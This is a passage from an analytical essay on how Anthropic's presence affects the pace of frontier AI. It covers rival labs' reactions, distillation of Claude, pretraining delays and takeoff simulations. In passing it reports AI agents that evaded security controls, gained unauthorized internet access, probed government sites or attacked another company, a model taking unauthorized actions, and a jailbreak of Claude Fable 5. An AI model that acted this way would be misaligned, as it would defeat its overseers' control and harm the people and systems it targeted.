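| Meta's coding effort, from March 2026 | Reporters, who also named OpenAI | No known change | Added | Weak to moderate |

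OpenAI, Google and Meta have behaved more like Lee and Wilde's firms, which work harder when they have more rivals, than like Loury's. That counts against the idea that rivals would do more research if Anthropic were absent. But none of these cases shows that they would do as much as 5% less, the figure used earlier as an illustration. At the lower estimate, closing Sora could have raised OpenAI's research compute by 1.5% at most, and OpenAI would still have faced competition from Google without Anthropic. Meta's 6,500 people are a larger addition, but it's hard to say how much of their work advanced frontier AI.

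### Why coding agents matter more than other products

A lab that moves chips from video to coding may speed up AI without spending more on it. Brin told Google's staff that better coding was a step toward AI that can improve itself. A capable coding agent, combined with AI that can do mathematics and run experiments, could automate much of AI researchers' work. Sora might have made money with more users, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI's researchers write training code.

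A simple example gives an idea of the size. Suppose competition from Claude led OpenAI to improve Codex, and its researchers got 10% more done as a result:

1. If chips for experiments matter as much as researchers' work, and the number of chips stays the same, OpenAI's methods would improve about 5% faster.
2. If better methods account for half of all progress, and training compute for the rest, OpenAI's models would improve about 2.4% faster.
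3. Over a year, that is worth about nine days.

OpenAI would have wanted a better Codex anyway, so Anthropic is responsible only for how much sooner the improvement came. If it came six months sooner and coding agents raise output by 10%, the gain would be four or five days in all. The gain could be several times larger if agents raise output by much more than that, as some of METR's researchers believe they do at Anthropic, or it could be close to zero. By early 2026, OpenAI was already using Codex to build its own products, and Fortune reports that a team of four had used it to build Sora's Android app in 28 days.

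For the same reason, a reaction to Claude Code may matter more than a reaction to Gemini 3. During the code red, OpenAI focused on ChatGPT as a consumer product, and Altman postponed work on AI agents to do so, according to Sun. In March, by contrast, OpenAI focused on agents. Anthropic is therefore the better guess for which competitor's pressure did more to speed up AI research, although the evidence that a launch date moved is stronger for Google.

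### Connecting models to tools

Rivals can also use what Anthropic makes. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard for connecting AI models to other software, such as calendars, databases and programming tools. Without a standard, developers might have to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with a tool, or up to 500 connections for ten applications and fifty tools. With MCP, each application and tool needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 60 implementations.

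The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, is one of the clearest cases of rivals adopting something Anthropic made. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would support MCP, and Google DeepMind followed in April. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the standard to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

OpenAI already had part of an equivalent to MCP. It had offered plugins for ChatGPT since early 2023 and a way for its models to call outside software since that summer, but it lacked a standard that its competitors would also accept. Someone would probably have supplied one within a year or so, because every lab selling agents needed it. MCP makes agents more useful to customers and can bring in revenue, but it doesn't make the underlying models more capable, so it probably affected how quickly people adopted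 AI more than how quickly AI improved.

Rivals can learn from a product that sells even if Anthropic publishes nothing about it. Anthropic released Claude Code, which programmers run from a text-based command window, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool that April, and Google did in June. All three labs had models that could write code, and independent programmers had already built tools of this kind, so OpenAI and Google could have got the idea without Anthropic. Anthropic's success mainly showed how much people would pay for such a tool.

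### Claude inside other labs

Some engineers at rival companies use Claude to try to catch up with Anthropic. Meta's engineers were using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex while they built MetaCode to replace both. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* describes guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI division could use the two tools. Meta feared accidental distillation, or training one model on another's outputs without meaning to. One memo told some teams to pause tasks that used the outside tools and warned of "serious escalations with partner companies," according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026).

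Meta chose to restrict these tools rather than give them up, so it evidently found them useful. Claude therefore gave a competing lab some direct help, at least until the limits took effect. But Codex was available for the same work, and Meta had relied on OpenAI before. *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta’s Llama AI, but also uses rival GPT-4* (Hays, 2024) reported that Meta's internal coding tool, Metamate, was already using OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside Meta's own Llama in 2024. Without Claude, Meta's engineers would have lost at most the difference between the best coding tool and the next best.

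That difference probably had some value in early 2026, when Google's own researchers thought Claude was ahead. But Meta isn't a leading lab, so saving its engineers a bit of time would have done little to advance the frontier. Claude's help would matter more if researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind depended on it, but OpenAI has Codex, and Brin told Gemini's engineers to use Google's own agents.

### Chinese labs training on Claude's outputs

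In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot over 3.4 million, mostly to copy Claude's skill at coding and using tools. DeepSeek made only about 150,000. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against criteria so that the grades could train another model.

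In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter, according to Reuters. It wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 a day.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A Claude launch can thus affect what a rival trains on almost immediately, far sooner than the rival could reorganize its own research.

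Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, and that other companies saw some of the same people on their own systems. The counts are probably about right. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers improved anyone's models, and DeepSeek's 150,000 seem too few to have made a large difference. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would look less effective if the labs had caught up through their own ingenuity.

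Fortune (2026) covered the debate over whether this was theft or normal industry practice. The Chinese labs could largely have learned the same things elsewhere, which matters more for the pace of AI. Just Security notes that three American developers reported large-scale extraction that February. OpenAI, for example, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. Without Claude, the operators could have sent more of their questions to ChatGPT, but they would have missed whatever Claude did better, which at the time was mainly coding.

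Copying also does more to help a lab catch up than to help it take the lead. Osmonbekov (2026) describes distillation as a cheaper way for Alibaba to close an already narrowing gap. A model trained on Claude's answers usually won't be better than Claude, at least at the skills it copied, so distillation doesn't advance the frontier if the leader alone defines it.

Anthropic's work could still affect the frontier indirectly. Without Anthropic, the first model to match GPT-5.2 Pro would have been Moonshot's Kimi K3, seven months later. If Claude's outputs helped Moonshot build K3, OpenAI's lead might have lasted even longer without Anthropic. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Claude's outputs helped, and the company could have used OpenAI's instead.

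Anthropic warned in its June letter that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview. The operators would presumably have had to learn from weaker versions of Claude, because Anthropic had given only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Keeping a model private limits this kind of spillover, because outsiders need access to a model to distill it.

### Published research and people

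Much of Anthropic's published research is on safety and how models work internally, but some of it is also useful for building models. In 2022 it described constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback replaces some of the human ratings used in training. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model credits this approach.

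At least one rival used an Anthropic paper in building a leading model. But training chatbots with human ratings already worked, and other labs were also experimenting with feedback from AI. Constitutional AI probably saved rivals money and some time, but they probably wouldn't have been stuck without it.

Anthropic shared much less about reasoning models, probably the most important advance of the past few years. OpenAI released the first one, and DeepSeek published detailed instructions for training one in January 2025, a month before Anthropic released its first reasoning model. Other labs could learn more about the technique from DeepSeek than from Anthropic.

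Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The best-known moves have brought people to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, joined in May 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, joined that August. Schulman left after about six months for Thinking Machines, a new company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. A move like his could carry ideas from Anthropic to a competitor, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them mattered.

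Anthropic's rivals also get ideas from each other by hiring researchers. By December 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Thinking Machines and Meta's new superintelligence lab, according to Goldman. Meta could therefore learn how OpenAI built its models directly from people who had worked there, regardless of what it could learn from Claude.

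## Episodes in which Anthropic held back or was shut out

At least five times since 2022, Anthropic has held back a model or the government has stopped it from selling one. These episodes offer another way to judge what rivals would do if Anthropic had a smaller presence. Something else was changing each time, so a rival's next move may have had another cause.

### The Claude that stayed in the lab

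By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot that it was keeping for safety research. Anthropic says it began offering Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public AI had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic released Claude publicly on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Anthropic's restraint may have postponed the chatbot boom, but it didn't prevent it. If Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022, and Claude had caught on as ChatGPT did, the rush of money into AI would have started almost four months earlier. It's doubtful that Claude would have caught on that way, because few people had heard of Anthropic.

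Reporting by Karen Hao suggests that Anthropic also hurried OpenAI. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had been preparing to launch GPT-4 when rumors spread among its staff that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks, using its existing GPT-3.5 model. In February 2023, Kevin Roose had reported in The New York Times that OpenAI's executives feared a rival would upstage them, and that the launch came thirteen days after staff got the assignment.

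OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and did so. So without the rumors, the first hugely popular chatbot would probably have arrived at most 104 days later than it did. OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August, so the early launch didn't create any new capability. The money and the alarm at Google did come sooner, which may or may not have sped up later models.

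Anthropic may not deserve all the credit or blame for ChatGPT's release. Some OpenAI executives also wanted to see how people used a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, which made headlines in June 2022 when one of its engineers said it was sentient, and Meta put its own chatbot online that August. Fear of Google might have been enough to prompt the release. But Hao and Warzel name Anthropic, and theirs is the most specific account available.

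Anthropic probably delayed the boom a little by not releasing Claude at once, but the boom may still have arrived up to three and a half months earlier than it would have without the company. OpenAI seems to have reacted to a product that Anthropic hadn't launched, so a lab can't remove the pressure it puts on rivals just by holding back a release. Staying small wouldn't have removed it either, because Anthropic was still small in 2022.

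Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Holding Claude back in 2022 fits that description. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

### Mythos Preview and its rivals

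In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

OpenAI had a similar model 30 days later, if GPT-5.5-Cyber was as capable as Axios' source said. OpenAI restricted its model too, so it didn't try to win customers by offering everyone the ability that Anthropic had restricted in Mythos.

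Results from the UK AI Security Institute show only that OpenAI caught up within eight months, so they can't confirm the 30-day figure. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed on the institute's hardest network, but it may still have matched Mythos Preview, which had passed only an easier test. The institute ran its December tests with the models' safeguards off, so those results show what OpenAI had built, not what its customers could do with it.

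Google reacted even though it had nothing comparable to offer. Reuters reported that in April, as Mythos Preview put Anthropic ahead, Sergey Brin spoke to hundreds of employees and urged DeepMind to work faster. TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) describes Google as trying to catch up after both Mythos and OpenAI's updates. Announcing Mythos was evidently enough to alarm Google, even though the public couldn't use the model.

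But Google's next flagship model didn't come out sooner. Reuters reported that by August, Google had delayed the new Gemini by two months because it still trailed rivals at coding and some other tasks in internal tests. A strong competitor can delay a launch if a company would rather be late than release a weaker model than its rivals'. Google's researchers may still have been working faster during that time.

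The restriction probably did little to slow Anthropic's own research, although the company gave up some revenue that would have paid for chips later. Its staff could use Mythos Preview while outsiders couldn't, and rivals couldn't easily train on the model's answers. Keeping a model private can therefore help its developer stay ahead as well as protect the public from hackers.

### The order of June 12

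Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9. On June 12, the White House used national security powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safety controls, that had appeared on X two days earlier. Anthropic said the technique revealed only minor flaws that were already known. But the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had to disable both models for every customer.

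Of the five episodes, this is the closest to a random shock, because neither Anthropic nor its rivals chose the date. The strongest Claude models were off the market for a time.

OpenAI didn't visibly hurry to take advantage of Fable 5's absence. Its next numbered model, GPT-5.6, came out in July, after a longer gap than usual. OpenAI may have felt less pressure without Fable 5 on the market, or GPT-5.6 may not have been ready. The interruption was too short to tell which, since training a new model takes months. Fable was back on sale by October at the latest.

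The order doesn't seem to have done Anthropic lasting commercial harm, since its revenue rose by almost half from the second quarter to the third. Many customers could have switched to an older Claude rather than to a rival, so even the sudden loss of a lab's best models is a poor test of what would happen if the whole lab disappeared.

### The delayed training run

Amodei announced the most relevant case on November 30, 2026, because it affects the making of a model as well as its sale. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to a model's release, but Anthropic had made several separate changes:

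| What Anthropic changed | Details | Likely effect on its research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Moved from November to January or later | That model arrives up to six weeks late, or more if the delay grows |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until programs that detect misuse improve | Little, since staff can still use the models |
| Use of one frontier model inside the company | Limited during further testing | Some, for as long as it lasted |
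| Waiting period | 14 days before a new frontier model may help improve future ones | Slight |
| Staff | More than 100 moving to safety and security, after dozens earlier | Possibly large if the moves last |

Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

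The staff moves could matter more than the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the people now moving come from pretraining, inference, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dozens who moved earlier did so indefinitely.

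Anthropic hasn't said how large those teams were, so outsiders can't work out what share of its capabilities research it gave up. Some of the work may also help capabilities indirectly, because a model that reliably does what people want is more useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April. That move probably slowed its products more than its research.

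Nolan notes that Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the perhaps 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the industry. If a new model made researchers 10% faster than the previous one, they would lose 1.4 days of work by going without it for 14 days, and six to nine days of work by going without it for 60 to 90. If the model made them twice as fast, they would lose two weeks of work during a 14-day wait.

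### Whether six weeks is a lot

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. This is about right as a claim about Anthropic's position. At its recent pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly 1.6 points in six weeks, and GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points.

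If only the leading lab moves the frontier, a six-week delay to Anthropic can set the frontier back by no more than the lead Anthropic would otherwise have had, which might be two weeks or nothing. The AI Futures Project has modeled the effect on dangerous capabilities as a matter of days.

The delay might set Anthropic back by less than the full six weeks. Its chips can run smaller experiments or serve customers in the meantime, and the experiments may improve the eventual training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would surely blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

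Outsiders can't settle whether a large run had really been due to start in November, because Anthropic hasn't published its original schedule. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to training plans, those evaluators could find out.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, despite the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Traders may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have liked the company's caution. But Nolan reports that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, which could also have moved the price.

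The announcement did not address the objections of Anthropic's harshest critics. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan describes prominent safety researchers who have broken with the company, some of whom accuse it of pushing the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, a six-week pause now would undo little of that effect, because rivals have already seen what is possible.

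Dave Karpf had made a different objection in September, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the training delay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing down all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. It also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off the stock market listing. The delay is some evidence against Karpf's view, since it sets Anthropic back if the original schedule was genuine. But Anthropic set the terms of the delay and can end it whenever it likes.

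### What the other labs did by early December

Rivals had only a few days to respond, unless they heard about the delay privately. No lab could redesign a training program in that time, so anything OpenAI or Google released in November is poor evidence of how they will react.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of safeguards before each increase. They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the idea a week earlier, so the essay wasn't just a reply to Amodei.

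Altman and Brockman didn't announce a matching delay. They argued for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, which suggests that OpenAI won't slow down much just because Anthropic has. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

They did point to OpenAI's own earlier halt, which they said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models in September after one got around security controls and gained unauthorized internet access. It was the second such halt in three months, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

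Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says OpenAI's September halt ended on October 1 after 11 days, which would put its start around September 20. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to stop on September 25, which would make the halt about six days long. Anthropic's planned delay is several times as long on either count, though OpenAI's halt may have interrupted more work that was already running.

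Google's public position was the least cautious. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, quotes DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that staying at the frontier is the top priority. Google had released four versions of Gemini in about 50 days. Kavukcuoglu spoke before Amodei announced the delay, so he wasn't responding to it, but a company with that priority seems unlikely to wait for Anthropic.

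Google began a run of launches within weeks of OpenAI's halt, and in late October Gemini 4 Carbon briefly took first place on Artificial Analysis' index. This seems to match Favaro and Clark's prediction that when one lab stops, another takes the lead, but Google would probably have launched those models that autumn whatever OpenAI did. It had been working on them for months and had already delayed its flagship once.

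There had been signs of a wider slowdown in the summer. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the labs had no formal agreement, but that the White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release. By September 1, Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

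The slowdown more likely happened because several labs had similar accidents and faced the same pressure from Washington than because one lab's restraint encouraged another's. OpenAI halted training in July after its agent attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and Google was late because Gemini wasn't good enough at coding. Because several labs slowed down for different reasons, this episode can't show how any of them would respond if Anthropic alone held back.

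By early December, nobody had clearly slowed, held or sped up in response to Anthropic's delay. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier, according to Karpf, but that did not commit either of them to act.

### The Pentagon's exclusion

In February 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to a post on longform.social, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. When it didn't, he designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies from hostile countries. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude.

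The Pentagon had to wait only a few hours for another frontier lab to offer its services. That same night, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and xAI had reached a similar deal days earlier.

Replacing Claude in daily work took longer. Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, and the military was reportedly still using it when the war with Iran began the next day. Staff had to move software and procedures they had built around Claude, and new models needed approval for secret material. A rival that has signed a contract is willing to do the work but may not have started it.

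This is good evidence that rivals can replace Anthropic as a supplier, but very weak evidence about the pace of research. OpenAI and xAI offered models they already had, and Anthropic kept its researchers and chips. Little money was at stake, too. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had contracts of the same size.

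The exclusion could have affected research less directly. Some engineers might have joined Anthropic because it refused, or left OpenAI because it agreed, and investors might have worried about Anthropic's future. But Anthropic's revenue grew faster than ever in the months that followed, so any harm to its ability to buy chips was hard to see.

### Five episodes without a control group

Rivals did not get Anthropic's chips in any of these episodes, and at most a few of its people can have moved to them, so the episodes are almost useless for estimating the replacement share, r. They mainly concern how rivals respond to what Anthropic announces and sells. The evidence from 2022 and from Mythos Preview agrees fairly well that rivals paid attention to what they believed Anthropic had, whether or not the public could use it.

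Anthropic also chose when to hold back in three of the five cases, and it may do so mainly when it expects to lose little by waiting. In 2022 it had no large business to lose. In April 2026 it had a strong model that it could still sell to selected customers. Rivals might react differently to a lab that held back while short of money or falling behind.

The training delay could become a better test if it lasts. The useful evidence would be when Anthropic's next model finishes training, when another lab first matches it, and whether OpenAI or Google changed the start of a large training run after November 30. If Anthropic's model comes six weeks late and a rival reaches the same level first on its existing schedule, the delay will have put Anthropic behind that rival and held back the frontier by less than six weeks. If Anthropic still gets there first, the delay will have held back the frontier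 by the full six weeks.

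## Simulations of delays and of lost computing power

If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks late, later advances may be delayed by less than six weeks, because its researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime that later models can use. Estimating how much of the delay carries over to later advances requires a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. The best-known one comes from the AI Futures Project.

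### The AI Futures Project's model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the simulation, which follows a leading AI project through a loop:

1. The project divides its chips among training new models, running experiments and running AI programmers.
2. Human and AI programmers write the code for the experiments.
3. The project learns more from each experiment if it has good "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
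4. What it learns goes into better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same training chips.
5. That model does more of the coding, and eventually has better taste than the human researchers, so the next round goes faster.

Good ideas get harder to find, which holds the loop back. A shortage of chips can also hold it back, because faster coding helps less and less if the project can't test what its programmers write. In the fastest simulations, AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas.

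The model predicts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the research taste of the best human researcher and fully automates AI research. A later one is the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do nearly all white-collar work. The last is superintelligence. Forecasters call the period of rapid self-improvement spanning these milestones "takeoff."

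Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and its creators call the rest intuitive guesses. They therefore run it many times with different guesses and report the median, the result that half the runs exceed.

The model's forecasts did badly on a recent test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to infer that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They couldn't firmly establish which part of the model was wrong. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

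### How six weeks becomes three days

The day after Amodei announced the training delay, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published estimates of its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

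The effect is small because researchers can do everything else on schedule. If the delayed model would have made research 10% faster, they lose 4.2 days of work by going without it for 42 days. By the same arithmetic, Lifland's result corresponds to a speedup of about 5% to 7%. The delayed model itself could still be six weeks late, which matters to anyone worried about that model in particular.

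A waiting period is different because it applies again to each new model. It also loses more time as takeoff goes on, since each new model is a bigger improvement on the last. If every new model late in takeoff doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait with the old model loses a week, and four such waits lose four weeks.

Lifland estimated the effect of keeping a waiting period throughout takeoff. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

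| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. The two sets of results are consistent, with longer delays to later milestones, but this is weak evidence that either is right because both come from the same group's model.

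Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period doesn't slow progress more because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They find that even the 60-day wait would add only about four months, and compare this with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

A waiting period delays AI more when takeoff is fast, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) points out. The paper suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest, so the rule has little effect. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect shorter delays than those in the table.

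Lifland also generously assumed that the 60 to 90 day period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own 14-day commitment is narrower, covering "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If Anthropic decides that a minor upgrade doesn't advance the frontier, its researchers can use the upgrade immediately. A series of minor upgrades could add up to a large one, and the researchers would then lose less than two weeks of work with a better model.

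### When only one lab waits

The simulated delays apply to the lab that follows the rule. The training delay and the 14-day wait bind only Anthropic, whereas Amodei proposes the 60 to 90 day wait as a law for all frontier AI companies. The model doesn't distinguish between a rule for one company and a rule for all of them, because it tracks a leading project. The example run that Lifland links to includes a leading American lab and a Chinese one, so it gives little information about what OpenAI or Google would do while Anthropic waited.

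If every American lab waits and no Chinese lab takes the lead, the simulated delay is a fair estimate of the delay to the frontier. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the risk of a Chinese lab taking the lead is manageable because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

If only Anthropic waits, its delay can set back the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose a 14-day waiting period makes Anthropic four weeks late in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

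| Anthropic's position without the wait | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| Two months ahead of the next lab | 4 weeks |
| Three weeks ahead | 3 weeks |
| One week ahead | 1 week |
| Behind another lab | None |

In the middle two cases, a rival also takes the lead. In this table, rivals don't react to the wait. Real rivals might slow down because Anthropic is less of a threat, or speed up because they have a chance to win.

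Judging by released models, Anthropic has recently been somewhere near the bottom of that table, at least outside software engineering. So the unilateral 14-day wait probably delays the frontier by much less than four weeks. This matters less for the six-week training delay, because even a three-day lead would be enough for its full simulated effect to reach the frontier.

### How much progress depends on chips

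In all these simulations, Anthropic keeps its chips. If it had stayed small, rivals would have had some of them and frontier research would have lost the rest. How much that loss slows progress depends on b, the exponent on research input in the slowdown formula, which was 0.5 in the earlier examples.

That value has some support. *Agreements Have a Clock* also uses 0.5 for research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa built an eight-parameter alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures model. Kwa's ranges imply a power between 0.52 and 0.88 for compute.

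These powers apply only to chips. Rivals would probably not have hired all of Anthropic's researchers, so the frontier would have lost some labor too. If it lost chips and labor in the same proportion, the powers for chips and labor would add up to 1 in Greenblatt's model and to between 0.8 and 1 in Kwa's. A b of 0.5 is reasonable if rivals would have hired nearly all of Anthropic's researchers, but too low if many of those researchers would have stayed out of frontier research.

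Here is the slowdown for several values of b, if Anthropic has a fifth of the labs' research input:

| b | Replacement share (r) of 0.3 | r of 0.6 | r of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.6% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.88 | 12.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% | 3% |

Raising b from its lowest value to its highest roughly doubles the slowdown, while lowering r from its highest value to its lowest makes the slowdown almost five times as large. The slowdown therefore depends more on who would have had Anthropic's chips than on how much chips matter to progress.

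Most of these values of b are guesses, though. Kwa calls the parameters in METR's simple model "basically educated guesses", taken partly from other models and partly from asking around. The closest thing to a measurement is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates how easily labs can replace chips with research labor. They can do so easily in its main version, but hardly at all in another version that accounts for the growing size of the experiments that frontier research needs.

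If the second version is right, a single value of b is misleading, because progress depends on whichever input is scarcer. Losing 8% of the chips would slow research by up to 8% if chips were the scarcer input, but would not slow it if researchers were. AI now does much of the coding at labs, and labs complain about a shortage of chips, which suggests that chips are scarcer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that labs need chips to run experiments, run AI researchers and train the final model, and that a shortage for any of these can hold up progress.

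### Whether good ideas need many chips

Evidence from past discoveries is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if no developer could use more than eight H100s, or more total computation than it took to train GPT-2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses small models to test improvements that work at any scale, and finds that together they were equivalent to having up to 3.5 times as much computing power.

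These findings suggest that a lab could lose many chips and still come up with good ideas. But the other half of Barnett's improvements needed more computing power than the caps allowed, and the amount needed for the demanding ones has doubled every year.

Even an idea that takes little computing power to discover can need a lot of it to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from could account for most of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scales, so some of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from having more computing power.

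Tadepalli makes a similar argument about Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's current acceleration. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add research chips as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for those chips brings AI's share below half. If that's right, chips account for more of Anthropic's recent progress, and it matters more who would otherwise have had them.

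### A smaller stock or slower growth

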